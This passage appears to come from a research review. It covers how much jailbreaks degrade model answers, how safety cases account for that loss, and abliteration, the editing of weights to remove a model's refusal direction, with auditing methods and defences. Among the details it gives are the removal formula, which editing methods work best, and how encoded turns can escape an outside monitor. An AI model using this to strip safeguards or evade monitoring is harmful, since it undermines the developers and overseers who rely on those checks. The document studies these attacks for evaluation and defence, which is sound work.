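Zhu and colleagues ran one preliminary test in which an agent had to search the web, delegate work to other agents and answer an open-ended biology task. They used a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained to answer all requests, so refusals should not explain any loss. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Under nine jailbreaks, five of them encoded, it scored 40% below this score on average, a loss several times larger than Opus 4.6 showed on multiple-choice questions. The loss from individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%.

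When the researchers gave an agent an encoded task, it decoded the instructions once and did the rest of the work in plain language, which an outside monitor would notice. They therefore told it to use the code throughout, but only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns stayed encoded, depending on the code. The 40% loss was therefore measured under partial concealment. Complete concealment might cause a larger loss, and an attacker who put more work into adapting the jailbreak might see a smaller one.

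Each jailbreak was also tested on only 30 tasks, so a score near 58.6% has a margin of error of up to about 18 percentage points. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the 7.7% loss applies to every task. The near-zero loss for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *AgentHarm* came from fairly easy tasks and a jailbreak that did not encode them.

### How far the averages can be trusted

All five models are Claude models from one developer. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other developers' models, but the five differ in age and training as well as capability, and any of these differences could affect how they handle a jailbreak.

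The averages also depend on the mix of attacks. Suppose encoded attacks cause a 40% loss and the others cause a 10% loss. With 19 encoded attacks and 9 others, the average loss is about 30%. With 9 encoded attacks and 19 others, it would be about 20% for the same model. An attacker would also look for a jailbreak that works and does little to reduce response quality, rather than an average one, and most of the 28 do not get past the classifiers that Anthropic now runs alongside its models.

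Guessing on multiple-choice questions also hides some of the damage. If a model guesses among GPQA Diamond's four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, where k is the share of questions it can answer without guessing. Haiku's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, a loss of 39.5%, but by this formula k fell from 53% to 19%, a loss of 64%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the same correction raises the loss only from 5.5% to 7.6%. So the damage to weak models is worse than the averages suggest, and the advantage of stronger models may be even greater.

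The answer options also helped the models. In five of the ten ways of asking, the model reasons in one reply and picks an answer in the next, and the message listing the options is in plain text even when the question is encoded. A model that had decoded half the question could often work out the rest from the options. Someone who wants a full set of instructions has no such list to give the model.

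Finally, the study assumes that a jailbreak damages harmless biology answers and harmful ones equally.

### Results on newer models

Some evidence from another developer's model points the same way. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. They give no figures for the loss, so it can't be compared numerically with Claude's. As they describe them, none of their three attacks encodes the question, so the Claude results would lead us to expect small losses.

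Most testing of newer models measures how hard the safeguards are to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for example, puts the cost of reliably jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each, but does not measure the quality of the answers afterwards. The trend in the Claude study suggests that models stronger than Opus 4.6 would lose even less quality on short questions, but this extrapolates from one model family.

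### Why a safety case should not count on the loss

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones that evidence can support or refute. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches one for an AI assistant. Hired attackers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The developer then uses a second model to estimate risk from those results.

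The argument accounts for lost quality in the grades given to the attackers' answers. Suppose the attackers get answers to 60 of 100 requests. If each answer has lost 33% of its value, the 60 answers count as about 40 full ones. If each has lost 8%, they count as about 55. If the true loss is 8% but a developer uses the 33% measured on an older model, the estimate will leave out more than a quarter of the help that attackers got. Clymer and colleagues want every such estimate to err on the side of caution, but this one would understate the help.

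Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the loss some weight in defending the safeguards meant to keep a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It estimates that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in five to ten, and it counts on a further reduction in risk because those jailbreaks would probably weaken the model.

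Part of the evidence came from a public challenge with eight harmful questions. Graders counted how many of the expected details each answer contained. Averaged over the questions, passing jailbroken answers scored about 29% lower than answers from a model without safeguards, though on one question they scored slightly higher. According to the report, much of the shortfall probably arose because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score. The scores may therefore be well below what the jailbreak could produce.

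A small trial gave stronger evidence about one jailbreak. Anthropic divided 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight and had them plan a dangerous biological task. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied the jailbreak. Experts graded the plans. The group with the unsafeguarded model did significantly better than both other groups. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with internet search, despite having an extra day to make up for technical problems.

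With eight people per group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a loss of only a few per cent. It is more consistent with the agent test than with the multiple-choice scores, since the participants worked on a long, open-ended plan. The report warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same damage.

A year later, Zhu and colleagues went further and advised developers not to rely on the loss at all in safety cases for frontier models. They reason that the loss shrinks as models improve and that some effective attacks avoid it almost entirely. They would let a developer discount the help a jailbroken model gives only after testing the particular model, jailbreak and task. That seems right even though the agent lost 40%, because the loss ranges from 2% to 76% across nine jailbreaks and an attacker can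 choose one with little loss.

Newer schemes for rating jailbreaks take the same case-by-case approach. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that scores "capability gain", or how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools. Poor output lowers the score. For example, if only some of a model's answers work and only an expert can tell which, the attacker still needs that expertise.

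Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a similar proposal from November 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The proposal scores a jailbreak's capability gain from 0 to 3. A jailbreak scores 3 if it leaves a model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards, and 0 if it offers nothing beyond existing tools. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

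Both schemes compare a jailbreak with the tools already available, so a large relative loss of ability does not guarantee a low rating. A very strong model that loses a third of its ability to a jailbreak could still help an attacker more than a weak model that loses none.

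## Auditing models whose weights were edited to stop refusing

Most of the quality loss from jailbreaks seems to come from rewriting or encoding the question. Someone who has a model's weights can leave the question unchanged and edit the model instead. Any quality loss then comes from the edit, and it can also affect answers to harmless requests because the edit applies to every request.

### The refusal direction

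As a model processes text, it represents each token as an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that every layer updates. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is the refusal direction. If r is that direction scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation x gives

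x′ = x − (r · x) r

In a two-dimensional example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the refusal direction r is (1, 0), removing the part of the activation that lies along r leaves (0, 4).

Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Since both interventions changed whether the models refused, the direction helps cause refusal and doesn't merely accompany it. The researchers noted that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and they offered their method as proof that such a direction exists, not as the best way to find it.

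In the same study, a prompt-based jailbreak also suppressed the refusal direction. When the researchers added an optimised suffix to harmful requests, Qwen 1.8B's activations had about as little of the refusal direction as they did on harmless requests. The researchers tested only one suffix on this one small model.

Researchers have since disagreed about whether one direction is enough to control refusal. According to Young's 2026 review, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that control refusal, and Piras and colleagues suppressed refusal better by removing several directions than by removing one. But Joad and colleagues found that distinct directions had nearly the same effect when used to steer a model, and Wang and colleagues could control safety refusals along a single dimension. Pan and colleagues' result falls in between. In Llama-3-8B, they found one dominant direction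 that governs refusal and smaller ones, such as one for role-play, that adjust it.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can represent refusal in several dimensions and still lose most of it when an edit removes only one. The number of dimensions may also depend on training. Labunets found in a small OLMo-2 model that training on more varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and make removing a single direction less effective.

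### Abliteration

Abliteration makes the removal permanent by editing the weights so that the model can no longer produce the refusal direction. It doesn't require ordinary fine-tuning or examples of harmful answers. Some later methods remove several directions. Others use optimisation to adjust the weights, without looking for a direction, until the model processes harmful prompts much as it processes harmless ones. They also try to keep its behaviour on harmless prompts the same.

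The 2024 edits seemed to reduce performance very little. On the largest model in each of five families, scores for general knowledge, science questions and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Only the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell for all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

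Their results also show that an auditor can underestimate an edit by testing only with the default system prompt. The edited Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate of 22.6% with that prompt and 79.9% without it. Anyone who can edit the weights can also delete the system prompt, so the second figure is the relevant one.

### Refusals against divergence

A stronger edit usually removes more refusals but moves the model further from the original. Auditors can plot this trade-off as a curve, with remaining refusals on one axis and KL divergence from the original model on harmless prompts on the other. An edit belongs on the curve if no other edit does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

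Suppose an auditor edits two cooking assistants, A and B, and asks each for 100 withheld recipes.

| Edit | A: refusals | A: divergence | B: refusals | B: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 40 | 0.02 | 60 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 15 | 0.08 | 45 | 0.08 |
| Strong | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.15 |

If the auditor allows a divergence of at most 0.1, the best edits leave 15 refusals in A and 45 in B, so B looks far more resistant. If the limit is 0.2, A still has 15 refusals but B has only 4. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on the limit, and a test at a single limit would not reveal this.

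Comparing single points from different models can also mislead. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, ran the same automated search on eight models and found that the models that diverged most from their originals also refused most (r = 0.87). Zephyr-7B refused 2 of 100 requests at a divergence of 0.076, and StableLM-2-12B refused 54 at 1.605. Each model contributed only one point from its own curve of refusals against divergence, and some models were harder to edit than others, so the correlation doesn't mean that stronger edits cause refusals.

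### What a first-token cap misses

Editing tools commonly measure divergence at the first token of the reply, averaged over a set of harmless prompts. A cap on this average limits how much an edit can change the probabilities of first tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.1 nats on a prompt means the probability of any group of first tokens has changed by at most √(0.1/2), or about 22 percentage points. An edit that made the cooking assistant start most of its harmless replies with nonsense would exceed the cap.

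The average can still be low when the edit has badly changed the response to one prompt. If 99 prompts have a divergence of 0.02 and one has a divergence of 5, the average is about 0.07, which is within a cap of 0.1. The cap also covers only the first token, so an edited assistant could begin every recipe correctly and still get the quantities wrong. If an edit leaves the first token unchanged but adds 0.05 nats at each of the next 99, the divergence over the whole reply is about 5 nats, but the measured divergence is zero.

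Divergence also counts changes that do no damage. Replacing "Here" with "Sure" at the start of a recipe could use up the whole divergence allowance without making the recipe worse.

### Five pairs of older and newer models

The developer of one optimisation-based method reported that removing directions works poorly on the latest models. Young tested this in November 2026 on an older and a newer model from each of four families, plus a smaller Qwen pair. Every model got the same search budget. For each method, the software kept the edit with the fewest refusals on a development set, among those with a first-token divergence of at most 0.1. The edited models then responded to 972 harmful prompts not used in the search, and the classifier WildGuard labelled the refusals.

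The next table shows the newer model's refusal rate on these prompts minus the older model's, in percentage points. The direction-based column averages three methods, or four for the small pair.

| Pair | Before editing | Direction-based editing | Optimisation-based editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
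| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Newer models were not consistently harder to edit. The OLMo pair fits the developer's account best. Before editing, its two models refused almost equally often. Removing directions left the newer model refusing far more often than the older one, but with the optimisation-based method this difference disappeared. In the larger Qwen pair, it was the optimisation-based method that did worse on the newer model.

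The column for unedited models matters because a newer model may refuse more after editing only because it refused more before. The newer Mistral Small refused 73.6% of the prompts before editing, compared with 55.7% for the older one. After direction-based editing, both refused about 14%. Judged by that final rate alone, the two were equally resistant, but the edit lowered refusal by about 60 percentage points in the newer model and about 42 in the older one.

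The Gemma result depends on the prompts. Young compiled 200 of the 972 prompts from collections of requests for malicious code, and on those the newer Gemma kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one after direction-based editing. On the other 772, which came from public test sets, it kept 6.8 points less. One of the three direction-based edits also failed on Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of the prompts before the edit and 90.1% after. An auditor who tried only that method would have concluded that the model was almost impossible to edit, but the optimisation-based method reduced its refusal rate to 0.6%.

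An attacker could reach lower refusal rates than these. Young also tested eight edited models already published by others, and four of them refused less than the study's best edit of the same original. One version of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% for the study's best edit. Measured over whole replies, these four diverged further from their originals than the study's edits did, but their average benchmark scores were within a point of the originals'.

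### How much a second run can change

The automated search starts from random choices, so repeating it can produce a different edit. Young repeated all ten searches on the small Qwen pair, and the refusal rate changed significantly every time, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. Under the optimisation-based method, the newer model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one in the first run, but there was no difference in the second.

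Young estimated from these repeats that a single run has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Comparing two models involves two runs, so the difference has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 20 points. Only 5 of the 16 comparisons by method in the four larger pairs showed a difference of more than twice that standard deviation.

The direction-based averages are steadier because each combines three methods. For OLMo, the 95% interval runs from 22 to 52 points. Each optimisation-based result rests on one run per model, so the intervals are wider, running from −51.6 to −0.5 points for Gemma and from 8.8 to 59.9 for Qwen. These two intervals exclude zero only if runs vary equally at every level of refusal. If runs vary less near 0% and 100%, as percentages often do, both intervals include zero, and the OLMo increase is the only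 one of the larger pairs' results whose interval still excludes it.

Even that assumes larger models vary as much as smaller ones. Young measured the variation on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters and applied it to models with 22 to 32 billion. The larger models might vary more or less, and there is no way to check with only one run of each.

### Keyword counts on edited models

The search counted refusals by looking for stock phrases in the first 100 tokens of each reply. Averaged over the 42 edited models, its refusal rate was within half a point of WildGuard's. For individual models, the two rates differed by an average of 7 points, with WildGuard's higher for some models and lower for others.

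When Young searched the full replies, keyword matching gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, mostly because it picked up warnings near the end of long answers. The two methods also agreed less often on individual replies from the edited models, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, compared with 0.73 for the original models. Nobody labelled these replies by hand, so the study can't show which method was more accurate.

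In the 2025 comparison, keyword matching classified half of the edited Qwen2.5-7B's replies to 150 harmful prompts as refusals, while a classifier trained to separate refusals from disclaimers found none. Young's keyword list included words such as "illegal", which can appear in an answer as easily as in a refusal. The 42 refusals that the same list found for this model in the eight-model comparison may therefore include many answers with a warning attached.

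A judge can also be connected to the model it judges through a shared developer or dataset. OLMo's developer made WildGuard and trained both OLMo models on prompts from WildGuard's dataset. The OLMo increase was 36.9 points with WildGuard as the judge and 32.3 with a second judge, Qwen3Guard, so the result doesn't depend on this connection.

In the four larger pairs, the HarmBench classifier labelled about three quarters of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful. Across all five pairs, the length limit cut off two thirds of the non-refusals, so it is unclear whether they would have answered fully.

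### What the edits cost in ability

The 2025 comparison includes benchmark scores from before and after editing for three models. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, after editing by an automated search and by two simpler, single-pass tools. The divergence shown is for the automated search.

| Model | Original | Automated search | First single-pass tool | Second single-pass tool | First-token divergence |
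|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% | 0.317 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% | 70.5% | 0.248 |

Yi's accuracy fell by 18.8 points under the automated search, more than a quarter of its normal level. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.6 points, so an auditor who tested only knowledge would have missed most of the damage. First-token divergence did not predict the loss of accuracy either. Mistral's divergence was about seven times DeepSeek's, yet Mistral lost almost no accuracy, while DeepSeek lost 4.5 points.

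Young's comparison gives no refusal rates for the single-pass tools, which weakens the conclusion that they preserved ability better. A tool that changed nothing would have preserved ability perfectly, so the tools need to be compared at the same level of remaining refusal. Each result also comes from one run, and Yi accounts for most of the automated search's average loss of ability.

The 2026 study capped divergence and tested more models. Its 42 main edits changed the average score on five benchmarks by −4.2 to +0.9 points. Across 56 edited models, first-token divergence had essentially no correlation with the change in ability (−0.03). Young also used a measure that covers whole replies. He took the original models' replies to 350 harmless prompts and calculated how much less probable each token became, on average, under the edited model. This measure's correlation with the change in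 ability was −0.48, so models with larger drops in probability tended to lose more ability.

In the worst case, the search selected an edit that stayed under the cap of 0.1 but greatly lowered the model's benchmark scores. Young adapted one direction-based edit to suit the architecture of Gemma-4-31B, and the adapted version cut refusals by a further 20 points. The model's average benchmark score fell by 21.4 points. Most of that drop came from programming, with a loss of 53 points on HumanEval, compared with about 10 on a harder version of MMLU.

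### Training a model to resist the edit

One defence simulates the edit during training and penalises the model if it becomes harmful. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, call their version abliteration-resistant tuning. It cut attack success from 99% to 65% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 93% to 49% on Gemma3-1B. An attack counted as successful if any one of many edited versions of the model answered the request, so these rates apply to a persistent attacker. The defence also made Gemma refuse 11% of ordinary harmless instructions, up from none.

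The same paper tested safeguards that other researchers had built to withstand harmful fine-tuning. One of them, SEAM, is designed so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general ability. On the BeaverTails test, the attack success rate against SEAM was 2% before abliteration and 73% after. Another, TAR, trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. On BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded against TAR 26% of the time in the paper's main comparison but 83% in a later comparison of defences. TAR had also cut the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4% before any attack, so some of its apparent resistance may be lost ability.

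Kuo and colleagues conclude that a safeguard remains vulnerable to simple attacks if it suppresses harmful answers but leaves the harmful knowledge in the model. Their results support this but don't show that removing the knowledge would be practical.

### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that short, uniform refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction, which makes it easy to remove. They trained three small models to refuse at greater length, giving a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. The cooking assistant might describe the history of the cake, decline to give the recipe, and explain that the owner wants to keep it private.

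| Model | Refusals after editing, ordinary → longer | MMLU with longer refusals, before → after editing | Coherent replies after editing, with longer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% → 92.7% | 46.4% → 41.8% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% → 90.9% | 65.0% → 64.5% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% → 96.7% | 59.6% → 54.4% | 96.2% |

The edit damaged two of the models with longer refusals more than it damaged their ordinary versions, which lost about a point on MMLU and stayed fully coherent. This helps a defender because the attacker ends up with a worse model. Before any edit, the longer refusals had lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points.

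The refusal figures may be too high, however. The judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so a reply that gave only the neutral overview, or made no sense, could count as a refusal. A check of the first few tokens would miss refusals that come after the overview. Abu Shairah and colleagues also tested only edits that remove a single direction, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. An optimisation-based edit would be a harder test.

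### Decoys, and retests of earlier defences

A different approach leaves the refusal direction in place but makes the attacker misestimate it. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) add a strong signal that appears on harmful prompts but is unrelated to refusal. If the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts has a refusal component of size 1 and a perpendicular decoy component of size 10, the estimated direction points about 84 degrees away from refusal. The paper proves a bound of this kind on the overlap between the estimated and true refusal directions, but the bound doesn't cover an attacker who removes one direction, measures again and removes the next.

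The researchers tested that attacker too, and retested several earlier defences on Llama-3-8B. In the table below, the first column shows how many harmless but alarming-sounding requests the defended model still answered, and the attack columns show success rates.

| Defence | Harmless requests answered | Removing one direction | Automated weight editing | Repeated removal, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
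| None | 94.8% | 85.1% | 88.7% | – |
| Circuit breakers | 95.6% | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% |
| ReFAT | 60.4% | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| RepBend | 98.4% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |
| Decoys | 91.6% | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% |

ReFAT trains a model to refuse even with its refusal direction removed. Young reports that in the original ReFAT paper, the method cut attack success on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. In the retest, ReFAT worked against the attack it was trained on, but automated weight editing succeeded almost as often as it did with no defence. RepBend, which reshapes the model's internal representations of harmful and safe text, held up best in the retest, but removing one direction still succeeded against it 81% of the time on Mistral-7B.

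Repeated removal broke every defence in the table more than half the time. The 65% for decoys comes from a version with more varied decoys than the version in the other columns. The attack also lowered response quality. By the last round, the decoy-protected model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of instruction-following, had fallen from about 7.4 to 5.8.

A low success rate can also mean the attack broke the model. Automated editing never succeeded against another defence, Triplet, but Muhamed and colleagues flagged that result because the edited model's text had deteriorated. They also assumed an attacker who does no fine-tuning and has no copy of the undefended model. Decoys can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

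### The order of checks

Most of these checks come from Young's recommended protocol. The order matters because each result is hard to interpret without the ones before it.

1. **Measure the original model.** Record its refusals, its over-refusals and its benchmark scores, with the same system prompt and settings as the edited model. Test the edited model without a system prompt as well.
2. **Count refusals on new prompts.** Use prompts from more than one source that played no part in the edit, and report each source separately. Allow replies long enough to finish, and sample several for each prompt.
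3. **Check the judges.** Score the replies with at least two, then have people label a sample where they disagree and a smaller one where they agree. With 100 disagreements, an error rate near 10% has a margin of about 6 percentage points.
4. **Measure the change over whole replies.** Report first-token divergence, but don't treat a low value as evidence of quality.
5. **Test ability, including mathematics and programming.** A knowledge test would have missed most of the damage to Yi.
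6. **Repeat the edit before calling a model resistant.** Use at least one direction-based and one optimisation-based method, run each at least twice, and compare the results at more than one cap on divergence.
7. **Attack any defence in ways it did not train for.** Include repeated removal and fine-tuning, and check the quality of the replies each time, so that a broken model doesn't pass for a safe one.
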